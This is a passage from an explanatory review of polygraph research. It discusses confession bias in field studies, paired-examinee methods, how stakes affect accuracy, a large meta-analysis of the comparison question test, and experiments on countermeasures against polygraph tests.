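Researchers can also reduce the bias by looking for proof of guilt or innocence that does not depend on the polygraph. If a burglar confesses because police caught him at another house, his earlier polygraph result did not lead to the confession. People who passed should then be about as likely to enter the study as people who failed, and *f* and *p* would be roughly equal. Patrick and Iacono took this approach in a 1991 study subtitled *The problem of sampling bias*. They took all the cases from a set period and searched the complete police files instead of only the polygraph examiners' records.

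But such cases are scarce. In Raskin's 1976 study, the only early field study to report the figure, confessions resolved 17 percent of the tests from which he drew his cases. A researcher who also discards every confession that followed a failed test has even fewer left. The remaining cases may also be unusual in other ways, since police investigate some crimes for much longer than others.

In 1996, Honts graded cases by the strength of the proof, from a confession that led to new evidence down to no confirmation at all, and checked whether the polygraph was more accurate where the proof was stronger. Honts and Thurber report that it was not, and that accuracy was the same in cases resolved by physical evidence or witness statements as in cases resolved by confession. They add that none of the innocent suspects in that study was confirmed innocent by a confession made during a polygraph session.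 This is probably the best evidence that the bias is smaller than Iacono fears. It isn't conclusive, because physical evidence can also depend on the polygraph. The National Research Council notes that a failed test can redirect an investigation, so detectives may find the stolen goods in a man's garage because he failed the test and they searched there.

Before Iacono's chapter appeared in print, Raskin and colleagues knew of his argument that examiners interrogate mainly the suspects with the most incriminating charts. In the Secret Service study, they tested this by comparing charts from confirmed cases with charts from 20 people whose cases were unresolved. Among answers that the blind scorers judged deceptive, the average score was 5.7 points from zero when a confession confirmed the result and 4.9 when none did. Among answers the scorers judged truthful, the averages were 5.9 and 6.0.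 The pattern was in the direction Iacono predicted and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

This suggests that confessions select only slightly for charts with stronger reactions. But the comparison covers only suspects who failed the test, setting those who confessed against those who did not. The larger distortion in the formula comes from guilty suspects who passed, and nobody can identify them among the unresolved cases.

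### A laboratory model tried on suspects

Raskin and colleagues also used the Secret Service charts to test whether laboratory results hold for real suspects. They built a statistical model from the reactions of 100 volunteers in a mock-crime experiment, half of them guilty. The model correctly classified 90 percent of the guilty volunteers and 88 percent of the innocent ones. The researchers then applied it unchanged to the 63 suspects. It correctly classified 34 of the 37 liars (92 percent) but only 20 of the 26 truthful suspects (77 percent).

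With so few truthful suspects, the drop from 88 to 77 percent could be due to chance. But the suspects' physical reactions also differed from the volunteers'. On the researchers' index of sweating, where positive numbers again mean a stronger reaction to the comparison questions, innocent volunteers averaged 1.89 and truthful suspects 0.67. Guilty volunteers averaged –2.41 and lying suspects –2.95. Both groups of suspects therefore scored further in the direction that examiners read as deceptive than the corresponding volunteers did, and the same was true of blood pressure.

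The two groups were still far apart, so a test could separate them if examiners moved the cutoff, as Raskin and colleagues recommend. They also warn that computer models developed on volunteers are biased against truthful suspects. The comparison is less certain because the laboratory and the Secret Service recorded sweating differently, and because the field cases had been through the confession filter. That filter might explain the lying suspects' strong reactions. It is less likely to explain the truthful suspects' results, because the bias in Iacono's example favours innocent people who pass easily.

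This is some of the most useful evidence in the dispute over external validity, because the researchers applied the same measurements and the same model to both groups. The model was right for 89 percent of the volunteers and 86 percent of the suspects, but these overall figures hide a larger difference among people telling the truth. Nearly a quarter of the truthful suspects failed, compared with an eighth of the innocent volunteers.

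### Pairs of people who contradict each other

Two more recent studies, Ginton (2013) and Mao, Liang and Hu (2015), the second using Chinese cases, estimated accuracy without relying on confessions. They used pairs of examinees whose accounts could not both be true. For example, one person says he handed over the money, and the other says he never received it. The researcher doesn't know which of them is lying, but if exactly one is, two identical test results must include an error.

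In the simplest version, the test has the same chance *a* of being right about the liar and the truthful person in each pair, and the two results are independent. The test is then right about both people in a fraction *a*<sup>2</sup> of the pairs, wrong about both in (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup>, and right about only one in 2*a*(1 − *a*). When it is right about only one, both people pass or both fail. If a researcher finds identical results in 32 of 100 pairs, solving 2*a*(1 − *a*) = 0.32 gives an accuracy of 80 or 20 percent, and it must be 80 if the test is better than chance. The researcher can also estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate separately by counting how many pairs both fail and how many both pass.

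Honts and Thurber report that the estimates from both studies agree with laboratory results and other field studies, though they concede that the method has problems. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar examined the method in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* and maintained that the CQT's error rate is unknown.

The weakest assumption is that the two results are independent. An examiner who has just failed one of two people who contradict each other has good reason to expect the other to pass. Suppose he tosses a coin for the first person and always gives the second the opposite result. No pair will then have two identical results, so the equation gives an accuracy of 100 percent even though his results are no better than chance. Having a different examiner test each person would prevent this, provided that neither knew the other's result. The method also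 fails if both people are lying, or if one of them sincerely misremembers the events.

People in such pairs may also differ from other suspects. Some are accusers, who have less to fear from the test than the people they accuse. A good estimate of the test's accuracy for pairs might not hold for the only suspect in a burglary.

### Concealed information tests in real cases

There is much less field research on the CIT. In Israel, Eitan Elaad and colleagues tested it on suspects in real criminal investigations, and it missed many of the guilty ones. It did much worse than would be expected from mock-crime experiments, where its median accuracy index was slightly higher than the CQT's.

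Such a result is more likely to arise because the offenders had not noticed some of the details than because of confession bias. An investigator has to guess what a burglar remembers, whereas an experimenter can make sure that every guilty volunteer handles the envelope he will be asked about. If failing a CIT makes a guilty suspect more likely to confess, then the cases that researchers can confirm contain too few misses, and the true share of misses would be even higher.

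Critics of the CQT also worry less about missing guilty suspects than about innocent people failing the test. A CIT that misses many offenders can still be useful to the police if innocent people rarely fail it, because a failed test would then be strong evidence. Japanese police are in the best position to find out how often each error occurs, because they use the CIT so widely. But a study of their tests would have to follow up the suspects who showed no recognition as thoroughly as those who did, or it would have the same gap as the confession studies of the CQT.

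### Designs for better field research

The National Research Council thought researchers could do much better than they had. Its ideal was an experiment that randomly assigned real examinees to different kinds of test. Some would take an ordinary polygraph test. Others would take what looked like the same test, but the examiner would see the reactions of a different person in another room. The researchers would store the results without acting on them, then find out over the following years who had lied, using the same method for everyone. If examiners did as well with another person's reactions as with the examinee's own, the charts would be adding nothing to the interview.

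The Council also sketched five more modest designs. In the simplest, examiners would keep a log during routine tests, recording which questions drew reactions, exactly when the examinee admitted anything, and whether he did so because the examiner told him he had failed. Researchers could then separate confessions that the test produced from those it did not, and so estimate the size of the bias.

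In another design, agencies would train actors to lie or tell the truth and send them to examiners posing as ordinary job applicants. The researchers would know who was lying, as in a mock crime, while the examiner would believe the test was real. But the actors would still have little to lose. A third design would show the examiner someone else's reactions in place of some of a real examinee's. The agency would keep the genuine recordings and could still use them to guide an investigation.

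The fourth experiment would randomly vary how the machine displays a reaction, for instance showing sweating as conductance or as resistance, and compare the examiners' conclusions. In theory, conductance should work better, so the experiment would also test the physiological reasoning behind the polygraph. In the fifth, examiners would blindly score the charts of confessed spies, mixed with charts from randomly chosen colleagues who had taken the same kind of test. The spies would all have been caught without the polygraph, which would reduce the bias that affects confession studies.

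Field research on the polygraph faces considerable obstacles. Agencies that believe in the polygraph may think it unethical to withhold results or show an examiner false charts, and they could face lawsuits over mistakes made during research. In some cases, the truth would come out only after years, or never. The Council replied that medical researchers had faced all these problems in very similar forms and, with a great deal of public money, had found ways to overcome them or limit their effects.

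Fifteen years later, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar concluded that the quality of polygraph research had changed little. Honts and Thurber disagree with them about almost everything else, but their 2019 defence of field research relied on old case files, paired tests and exonerations, and cited no planned field trial of the kind the Council had proposed.

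## Whether higher stakes make lies easier or harder to detect

Psychologists have made opposite predictions about how a real suspect's fear affects a polygraph test. Experiments understate the test's accuracy on real suspects if fear makes liars easier to detect, but overstate it if fear makes truthful people react like liars.

### What fear could do to the scores

The optimistic prediction, that higher stakes make lies easier to detect, assumes that people react more strongly the more they worry about being caught. Higher stakes should then strengthen a guilty suspect's reactions to the relevant questions and an innocent suspect's reactions to the comparison questions. The National Research Council considers it plausible too that higher stakes make lies harder to detect, because an innocent suspect may be so afraid of a false accusation that he reacts to the relevant questions as a liar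 would.

An invented example shows how these predictions differ. Suppose an examiner scores each person by subtracting his reaction to the relevant questions from his reaction to the comparison questions. Negative scores again suggest deception, and the examiner fails everyone who scores below zero. In the laboratory, truthful people average +2 and liars –2, and each group's scores follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows three ways higher stakes might move the averages.

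| Effect of stakes | Truthful average | Liars' average | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Accuracy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (laboratory) | +2 | –2 | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Each group reacts more to the questions that should trouble it | +3 | –3 | 7% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Everyone reacts more to the accusation | +1 | –3 | 31% | 93% | 0.92 |
| The accusation alarms truthful people most | 0 | –3 | 50% | 93% | 0.86 |

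Higher stakes raise sensitivity to 93 percent in all three cases, which differ only in the results for truthful people. A field study that finds strong reactions in real liars therefore doesn't show whether the test works better or worse than in the laboratory.

If everyone reacts more to the accusation, the examiner can restore the laboratory error rates by lowering the cutoff from 0 to –1. If the accusation alarms truthful people most, no cutoff will restore those rates, because the two groups' scores overlap more. Fear may also make scores more variable. In the optimistic case, if the spread grew from 2 to 3 along with the averages, the test would be no more accurate than before.

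### Recognition under pressure

The CIT tests for recognition, so it should depend less on fear. Lykken wrote in 1974 that a guilty suspect who recognises the true answer should react most to it, whether he is frightened or calm.

Higher stakes might still help the examiner. People have stronger orienting responses to details that matter more to them, and the bathroom window used in a break-in matters more to a burglar facing prison than to a volunteer in a mock burglary. Under recognition theory, the CIT should therefore be at least as accurate when stakes are high. Innocent suspects should be no worse off, because fear should affect their responses to all the answer options equally.

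The National Research Council is more cautious, because the theory is also consistent with other predictions about stakes. For instance, a terrified burglar might react so strongly to every answer that the true one no longer stands out.

### Bonuses, instructions and electric shocks

Experimenters can compare small incentives with none, but they cannot threaten volunteers with prison. Kircher and colleagues found a link between rewards and accuracy in the CQT, but the National Research Council notes that they counted a $5 bonus as a strong incentive and that only one of their 14 experiments offered more than $20. The Council did not find the same effect in its own larger set of studies, which covered a wider range of incentives.

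There is more evidence on the CIT. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (2003) pooled 169 experimental conditions from 80 laboratory studies that measured sweating. It expressed accuracy as the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages for guilty and innocent volunteers or, where every volunteer had something to hide, between average reactions to true and false answers.

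The average distance was 1.84 when researchers tried to motivate the volunteers and 1.36 when they did not. If the scores follow a bell curve, these distances correspond to accuracy indexes of about 0.90 and 0.83. Some researchers offered money or threatened punishment, while others only told volunteers that avoiding detection requires high intelligence and self-control.

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but motivation may not have caused all of it. Mock-crime studies tended to use both stronger motivation and more questions than studies in which volunteers hid the identity of a playing card. The number of questions seems to matter more than motivation, since conditions with at least five questions averaged 2.35 and those with fewer averaged 1.29. Individual experiments on motivation have also had mixed results. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad cite four publications that found an effect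 and six that did not. The National Research Council considered the meta-analysis suggestive but not definitive, partly because many of the studies had no innocent group.

Two of the experiments that found no effect used unusually strong threats. In 1966 Kugelmass and Lieblich gave police trainees in Israel a card test and presented it as part of the selection procedure. The researchers told some trainees that the test was only an equipment check, and others that it was meant to show whether the machine could detect their reactions. A third version of the instructions said that the test measured fitness for the police force, because a successful policeman can control his emotions. The researchers identified about the same number of cards under all three sets of instructions.

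In 1981 Bradley and Janisse told half their volunteers that they would get an electric shock if the polygraph classified them as guilty. The threat made no difference to the accuracy of either the CIT or the CQT, whether the researchers measured sweating, heart activity or pupil size. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad conclude from these two experiments that laboratory results seem to generalise to much higher levels of motivation and stress.

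That conclusion goes further than the experiments allow. Card tests normally have no innocent examinees, so the experiment with police trainees can't show how fear affects innocent people. The shock experiment bears more directly on the dispute because it included the CQT, but a momentary shock is a much smaller threat than a conviction that can change a person's life. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad acknowledge that their meta-analysis distinguished only two levels of motivation, and that whether the trend continues beyond them matters a great deal in practice.

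Research on people judging lies without instruments doesn't settle the question either. In 1989 DePaulo and Kirkendol reported that liars who badly wanted to succeed did worse when observers could see them, perhaps because the effort made them stiff and inhibited. But in a 2014 meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond found that liars' motivation had no significant effect on how easily their lies could be detected.

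### Cheating with something to lose

Researchers can raise the stakes further by giving people a chance to cheat on something that matters to them. *A method for evaluating the use of the polygraph* (Ginton, Daie and colleagues, 1982) did this with the Israeli policemen who took an aptitude test. As in a mock crime, the researchers knew who had cheated, but the men believed the investigation was real. The National Research Council found no other laboratory study of a specific incident in which the result could affect the examinees' future outside the polygraph room.

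All 15 men took a CQT, and three examiners judged each of them. One saw only the charts, another only watched the man's behaviour, and the third did both. The third examiner did best, and the one with only the charts did no better than the one who only watched.

This result is only weak evidence against the view that high stakes make the charts more informative, because the study was so small. Only two of the men had cheated, so an examiner's sensitivity could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The National Research Council judged the study too small to help estimate accuracy. Still, it is one of the few studies in which the researchers knew for certain who had lied and the examinees took the consequences seriously.

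### Comparing the reactions of volunteers and suspects

Another way to study stakes is to compare people's reactions. Raskin and colleagues used the same index of sweating for Secret Service suspects and mock-crime volunteers. The suspects scored further in the deceptive direction, by 1.22 points among truthful people but only 0.54 among liars.

The gap between liars and truthful people therefore fell from 4.30 points among the volunteers to 3.62 among the suspects. This looks most like the last row of the table, in which the accusation alarms truthful people most. Only 26 of the suspects were truthful, and the two settings recorded sweating differently, so the numbers are too uncertain to establish that the accusation had this effect. But they are hard to reconcile with the optimistic prediction that truthful suspects would react more strongly to the comparison questions than innocent volunteers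 did.

The two prison experiments suggest something similar. The CQT cleared far fewer innocent inmates in Patrick's experiment, which used a stronger threat, than in Raskin's, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

Ben-Shakhar and Elaad reanalysed the two Israeli field studies of the CIT by Elaad and colleagues and found an average distance of 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 2.09 in mock-crime experiments. Higher stakes evidently did not make up for the disadvantages of real cases. The examiners had only about two good questions per suspect and asked them straight after a CQT, when the suspects' reactions may already have faded.

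The false positive rates for innocent suspects were 2 and 5 percent in the two studies, about the same as in the laboratory. Recognition theory predicts this if fear affects every answer equally.

### 138 datasets on the CQT

The largest analysis of stakes and the CQT is the meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues. They included almost every English-language study of the CQT on a specific issue, even those that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard. Their 138 independent datasets contained 11,053 decisions, and 135 included both guilty and innocent people. More than 40 percent of the datasets had appeared too late for the National Research Council's review.

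Their measure of accuracy, the detection efficiency coefficient, is the correlation between actual guilt or innocence and the test result. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. A coefficient of 0.64 means that 82 percent of results are correct, and 0.76 means 88 percent, if there are equal numbers of liars and truthful people, both kinds of error are equally common, and no result is inconclusive.

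They classified each dataset by what depended on the result, and separately by whether it came from an experiment or the field:

| Group of datasets | Number | Average coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 26 | 0.61 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Some incentive | 57 | 0.65 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Real consequences | 51 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| All experiments | 85 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.67 |
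| All field studies | 50 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |

Honts and colleagues conclude that the polygraph's accuracy rises steadily with motivation and that the test works much the same way in the laboratory and the field. On this view, experiments slightly understate its accuracy on real suspects, especially when the volunteers have nothing to gain by passing. They recommend that experimenters always attach a reward or punishment to the result. They also argue that critics can no longer dismiss laboratory evidence for its low stakes.

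The results count against one version of the critics' case, that the CQT separates liars from truthful people only in the laboratory and fails completely once they have something to lose. If that were true, 50 field datasets would be unlikely to average 0.76, unless confession bias were extreme. But the main dispute is over how often the test errs with real suspects, and the meta-analysis is much less informative about that.

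### Are the stakes responsible?

Motivation and setting are so closely linked in these studies (with a correlation of 0.83) that their effects are nearly impossible to separate. All but one of the 51 datasets with real consequences came from field studies, so comparing high stakes with low stakes is almost the same as comparing the field with the laboratory. Field studies also differ from experiments in their examinees, their examiners, the crimes they cover and how researchers decide who was guilty.

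The experiments alone provide a better comparison, because researchers knew who was guilty whether or not they offered a reward. The average coefficient was 0.61 without an incentive and 0.66 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Incentives may have a small effect, but the evidence for a larger one comes almost entirely from the field studies. Honts and colleagues report that once they excluded those studies, none of the features they examined had a significant effect on accuracy.

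Calling the trend linear also adds little. The analysis has only three levels of motivation, and it treats the step from no reward to a small one as equal to the step from a small reward to the threat of prison. A straight line through these three points can't show how accuracy changes between a $100 bonus and a criminal charge.

Honts and colleagues report a test statistic of 333 for differences between the motivation groups, but only 12 for the difference between laboratory and field. The two analyses divide almost the same datasets. The main difference is that the first also separates experiments with incentives from those without, a contrast that produced a statistic of only 2.5 when the researchers analysed the experiments alone. It is hard to see how the same method could have produced both 333 and 12, so the 333 is poor evidence that motivation matters more than setting.

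Confession bias could explain the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.76. Suppose the test correctly classifies 82 percent of liars and 82 percent of truthful people in both the laboratory and the field, with no inconclusive results, and that guilty suspects are three times as likely to confess after failing as after passing, as in the National Research Council's example of 300 guilty suspects. A field study that relies on confessions would then report a sensitivity of 93 percent. Even if the results for innocent suspects were unaffected, the coefficient would rise from 0.64 to 0.76 in a sample with equal numbers of liars and truthful people.

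A stronger bias could hide a decline in accuracy. If guilty suspects were ten times as likely to confess after failing the test as after passing it, a study would report the same coefficient of 0.76 for a test that correctly classified only 77 percent of real suspects, a true coefficient of 0.54. These calculations don't show that the bias is this large. But with enough bias, the pattern that Honts and colleagues attribute to motivation would appear even if motivation had no effect or made the test somewhat worse.

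### The evidence from paired tests

Honts and colleagues answer this objection with the two studies of people who contradict each other, which estimate accuracy without relying on confessions. They argue that if confession bias had greatly inflated the field results, these studies should show lower accuracy. The coefficients were 0.72 in the Chinese study and 0.80 in Avital Ginton's, compared with a simple average of 0.71 for all field studies.

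This is a reasonable test of their claim, and the result supports it. But the paired estimates would also be too high if an examiner's verdict on one person influenced his verdict on the other. The test also rests on only two studies, while the problem affects almost all the others.

Psychologists still disagree about the method. Ginton defended it in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020) as a way to avoid the weaknesses of ordinary laboratory and field studies. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021). Honts and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and don't claim that paired testing has solved the problem of ground truth.

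They also call the methods used in the rest of the field research "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant". Nearly all of the studies rely on old police cases and confessions, and most don't specify the crimes under investigation. Many of the researchers give polygraph tests, receive funding for polygraph research or testify about it in court, and often don't disclose this. Honts and Mark Handler disclose that they are licensed examiners and expert witnesses themselves, and Handler edits the journal that publishes much of the research.

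When 50 studies share the same weakness, the errors it causes don't cancel out. If confessions determine which cases are included in all of them, adding more studies narrows the confidence interval around an average that is still too high. Honts and colleagues tested for publication bias and found none, but their test checks for missing small studies with poor results. It can't detect the omission of guilty suspects who passed and never confessed.

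The field results also vary widely. Honts and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the variation among field studies reflects real differences rather than sampling error, and they could not explain most of it. They warn against assuming that every CQT is highly accurate. So the average of 0.76 is a weak guide to how well a particular police force or examiner detects lies, even if confession bias is small.

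### Whether the test needs fear

Many examiners believe that the CQT works because liars fear detection. Honts and colleagues think their results refute this, since the test reached 0.61 in experiments where the volunteers had nothing to gain or lose. They prefer theories based on attention, on how much a question matters to the examinee, or on the mental effort of lying. They think motivation concentrates each person's attention on the questions that matter most to him, which are the relevant questions for a guilty suspect and the comparison questions for an innocent one.

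The polygraph test can probably work without much fear, but it may work for different reasons in the laboratory and the police station. Lykken argued in 1978 that volunteers experience a mock-crime test as a game rather than a threat, so the relevant questions produce orienting responses instead of fear or guilt. A guilty volunteer reacts to a question about the stolen money because he took it half an hour or a few days ago. The money means little to an innocent volunteer, so the comparison question easily disturbs him more than the relevant one. Honts and colleagues say that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar acknowledge that nobody has tested this idea.

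If Lykken was right, innocent volunteers are a poor substitute for innocent suspects. An innocent man accused of murder has good reason to find the question about the murder important. A theory based on attention must still explain why he would concentrate on a question about whether he ever hurt anyone instead of the one that could send him to prison.

In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate for practitioners, the psychologist Aldert Vrij said that a direct accusation produces a strong reaction in guilty and innocent people alike. He considers the CIT an excellent test and the CQT less convincing. The forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin replied that the polygraph records reactions linked to thinking and personal memory, and that things people have experienced tend to produce stronger reactions than accusations do. If so, an innocent suspect is partly protected by having no memory of the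 crime. But the Secret Service comparison suggests that this protection is weaker for real suspects than for volunteers.

Honts and colleagues examined 11 typical datasets for each level of motivation. In the two groups with low stakes, inconclusive results were almost unrelated to guilt. In the group with real consequences, truthful people received inconclusive results more often than liars did. This would happen if the threat of punishment shifted everyone's scores in the deceptive direction, moving truthful people into the inconclusive range and liars out of it.

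Confession bias could produce part of the same pattern, if guilty suspects with inconclusive charts confess less often and so drop out of the sample. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the stakes for people whose innocence they had established independently, and measure how their reactions to the relevant questions changed. Honts and colleagues say the field also lacks studies designed to test the theories based on attention and mental effort.

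## Examinees who try to beat the test

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from people with no training in countermeasures, which are anything an examinee does on purpose to change the result. Lykken claimed in 1981 that half of guilty suspects could pass a CQT if they were taught the theory and trained in a few simple methods. Most examiners thought such methods either failed or gave the examinee away.

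### Why a comparison is open to manipulation

A CQT score depends on the difference between two sets of reactions, and the charts don't show what caused either. An examinee who can alter one set without the other can therefore change his score. Being calmer or more agitated throughout the test should matter less, because it affects both sets and leaves the difference roughly the same.

The invented scores from the discussion of stakes show that liars can weaken the test with a small change in their scores. In the laboratory case, truthful people averaged +2 and liars −2, and a cutoff of 0 let 16 percent of the liars pass. If liars learn to raise their scores by 2 points, their average rises to 0, half of them pass, and the accuracy index falls from 0.92 to 0.76. The examiner could again catch 84 percent of the liars by raising the cutoff to +2, but would then fail half of the truthful people.

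The National Research Council considered this kind of manipulation entirely plausible, because people can bring many bodily reactions partly under conscious control. But the examinee must also tell the two kinds of question apart and hide the manipulation from a trained examiner. The Council knew of no research supporting the claim that people can easily learn all this. The CIT is open to similar manipulation, but only by people who recognise the true answers.

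### Fifteen minutes of training, then thirty

As a master's student, Charles Honts tested Lykken's claim in a mock-crime experiment with 48 psychology students, described in *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (Honts, 1982). Thirty-six of the students stole an examination paper, and 24 of those 36 received training in one of two physical methods. The training took no more than 15 minutes and included coaching on how to avoid being noticed. All 48 students could earn extra course credit by passing the test.

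The training had no significant effect on the results. An experienced examiner classified 52 percent of the students correctly and 6 percent incorrectly, and the results for the other 42 percent were inconclusive. Honts concluded that the CQT was robust against these countermeasures. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each group had only 12 students and many results were inconclusive.

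Honts and Robert Hodes then ran a second experiment with more thorough training. It had 57 students in three groups of 19: innocent, guilty without training, and guilty with training. The trained students learned both physical methods, took a practice test and were encouraged to practise at home. Their training still lasted no more than 30 minutes. *The Detection of Physical Countermeasures*, an article in the journal of the American Polygraph Association (1983), describes both experiments.

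Five of the 19 trained students passed, seven failed and seven had inconclusive results. None of the untrained guilty students passed. Honts and Hodes reported a 42 percent success rate for the trained students, excluding inconclusive results. Out of all 19, the rate was 26 percent, and with such a small group the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 51 percent. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the second method, the extra time and the practice test.

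*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (1994) gave a firmer estimate from a larger experiment. Honts, Raskin and Kircher tested 120 people from the general community, 100 of whom were guilty of a mock crime. They trained 80 of the guilty people in either a physical or a mental countermeasure, and about half of those 80 beat the CQT, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Lykken had predicted a similar result 13 years earlier.

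Examinees can also use countermeasures against the CIT. Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, tested 40 people, some of whom had learned how a CIT works and practised a countermeasure. Both the physical and the mental countermeasure reduced the test's accuracy, the physical one more so. Critics of the CQT usually recommend the CIT in its place. The CIT has a stronger theory, but a guilty suspect can still interfere with the comparison it relies on.

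### Mental strategies and drugs

The evidence on purely mental strategies is weaker and less consistent. In the 1994 experiment, they were as effective as physical ones, but the National Research Council concluded from the whole series of experiments by Honts and his colleagues that physical methods generally worked better and that combining the two was probably best.

Other laboratories have had mixed results. Joseph Kubis in 1962 and Wakamatsu in 1987 found that some mental strategies made the test less accurate. Elaad and Ben-Shakhar found only weak effects in 1991, as did Ben-Shakhar and Dolev in 1996. In a 1980 study by Michael Dawson, trained actors tried to beat a CQT by mental means alone and failed. Hypnotic suggestion also failed in a 1991 experiment by Timm.

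These experiments are hard to reconcile because few of the researchers checked how a strategy changed the reactions on the charts. According to the National Research Council, mental strategies seem to work mainly through changes in sweating. But Honts, Raskin and Kircher saw the strongest effects of the countermeasures they tested in heart and blood-vessel activity. Without a tested explanation of why a strategy works, nobody can say which examinees it would help or which kinds of test it would beat.

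Drugs seem to be less of a threat. In 1981 Waid and colleagues reported that a tranquilliser made guilty students harder to detect with a CIT. Iacono and colleagues later tested the same dose on other volunteers and found no effect from it or from two other drugs. The National Research Council still thought it too early to rule drugs out, because researchers had tested only a few, on students with little reason to fear the result.

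### Untrained and innocent people also try

Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, questioned 65 people who had taken part in four mock-crime experiments. About 60 percent of the guilty volunteers said they had tried to influence the test, without any training, but their attempts had no measurable effect on the results.

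Detailed information about the test doesn't seem to be enough either. In an experiment published in 1986, Louis Rovner explained the CQT and possible countermeasures to volunteers, and they did no better than people who had heard nothing. But Lykken claimed that information he gave to an inmate in Ohio enabled several prisoners to beat tests run by prison officials. The tests he described were real and had real consequences, but his evidence is only an anecdote.

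Innocent people also have a reason to try to beat the test, since they can fail it. Honts, Susan Amato and Anne Gordon studied this in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (2001), published in the journal of the American Polygraph Association. They recruited 192 people through newspaper advertisements and had half of them steal an envelope containing a dollar. Afterwards, 90 percent of the guilty people and 46 percent of the innocent ones said they had used at least one countermeasure.

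The innocent people who tried to beat the test seem to have reduced their chances of passing. They scored –3.9 on average, on the deceptive side of zero, while innocent people who did nothing averaged +4.6. Honts and his co-authors warn that innocent people who use countermeasures are likely to hurt their own case.

However, the attempts may not have caused the whole difference. Volunteers chose whether to try countermeasures, and innocent people alarmed by the accusation would have been more likely both to react to the relevant questions and to try them. The researchers also asked about countermeasures in the same debriefing in which they told people their results, so people who had just learned they had failed may have been more likely to recall an attempt.

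Trying to beat the test made no significant difference to guilty examinees' scores. This is weak evidence that untrained attempts do not make the test less accurate, because the comparison group was only ten guilty people who had not tried to beat it. The finding does agree with the 1988 results.

### Whether examiners notice

Countermeasures would matter much less if examiners could spot them. In the first student experiment, the examiner knew how many students had been trained and what methods they had learned. After watching each test and looking briefly at the charts, he correctly suspected only 9 of the 24 trained students and wrongly suspected 4 of the 12 innocent students. A second examiner, who knew nothing about the experiment and had only the charts, did no better, and the two hardly agreed on whom to suspect.

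In the second experiment, the examiner recognised 10 of the 19 trained students after watching them, including six of the seven who failed the test but only one of the five who passed. Students who used the countermeasures badly may have been easier to notice and less likely to pass. If so, an examiner who relies on his record of successful catches would be overconfident, because he would seldom learn about the people who fooled him.

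Judging by their own figures, Honts and Hodes seem slightly too harsh in concluding that the examiner could detect countermeasures no better than chance. When he studied the charts closely, he suspected about half of the trained students but only 2 of the 19 innocent ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. He still missed four of the five trained students who passed.

In the 2001 experiment, three instructors from the Defense Department's polygraph school rated how likely it was that each person had used a countermeasure. Their ratings had no relation to what people said they had done. In 576 judgments, the instructors reported countermeasures only 44 times, and 21 of those reports concerned innocent people. These results show that it is unsafe to accuse someone of using a countermeasure based on a chart. They don't show that the instructors would miss an effective countermeasure,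 because the instructors saw only the charts and many of the attempts may have been too weak to leave a trace.

In practice, examiners do accuse examinees of using countermeasures. A sergeant in the Ohio State Highway Patrol testified in a 1999 court case that people use countermeasures only to cover deception. Several agencies that use the polygraph for screening told the National Research Council that they may treat a suspected countermeasure the same way as a failed test. Because spies are so rare, the Council expected almost everyone these agencies suspected of using countermeasures to be innocent of any major security violation.

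### The profession's replies

Examiners have long argued from their own case files that attempts to distort a test are obvious. In a 1975 review of 100 deceptive people, the examiner Magiera reported that 90 percent of those tested about a specific incident had tried to distort the recordings. Another examiner, Brian Jayne, reviewed cases in which the examiner had reported deliberate distortion and found confirmed deception in 64 percent of them. Honts and Hodes object that Jayne counted only the attempts that examiners had noticed. Like the confession studies, his study omits the liars who succeeded. It also doesn't show whether examiners were wrong about some or all of the remaining 36 percent.

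Sensors that pick up small movements are a more promising way to detect physical countermeasures, and some polygraph equipment includes them. In 1987 Honts, Raskin and Kircher found that recordings of muscle activity could reveal physical countermeasures, and in 1990 Raskin and Kircher reported some further success with movement detectors. The National Research Council accepted that such devices can detect particular methods, but regarded their general usefulness as conjecture. It found no evidence that examiners can detect mental countermeasures. In the 1994 experiment, physical and mental countermeasures were both difficult to detect with instruments or by watching.

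Better training for examiners might also help, but the Council found no research on whether it does. A recent suggestion is to let a computer ask the questions so that the examiner can watch the examinee more closely. Donald Krapohl, Donnie Dutton and Dani Pruett compared automated and human questioning in 415 real tests, publishing the results in the journal of the American Polygraph Association in 2022. The proportions of passed, failed and inconclusive tests were about the same with both methods. The researchers did not measure whether examiners noticed more countermeasures.

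Honts, Amato and Gordon defend the polygraph by arguing that researchers have demonstrated a threat to the test only when an expert trained the examinee in person, and that few criminal suspects have access to such training. Anyone using a polygraph result should therefore consider how likely the examinee was to have had expert help.

This is a reasonable answer for an ordinary burglary suspect, and untrained attempts failed, which supports it. But the experts in these experiments were research assistants, and in one experiment half an hour of their coaching was enough for some students to pass. The answer does not work for an intelligence agency, because a hostile service can prepare its agents for the test. Honts and his co-authors say the experiments were meant to imitate this kind of preparation.

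### The same problem of external validity

The National Research Council doubted whether any of these results apply to real tests. Every experiment it reviewed used a mock crime, and in most the examiner was a researcher or an assistant rather than an experienced interrogator. The volunteers stood to lose at most a small reward. Most of the evidence that countermeasures work came from Honts and his colleagues, and the Council wanted other laboratories to confirm it.

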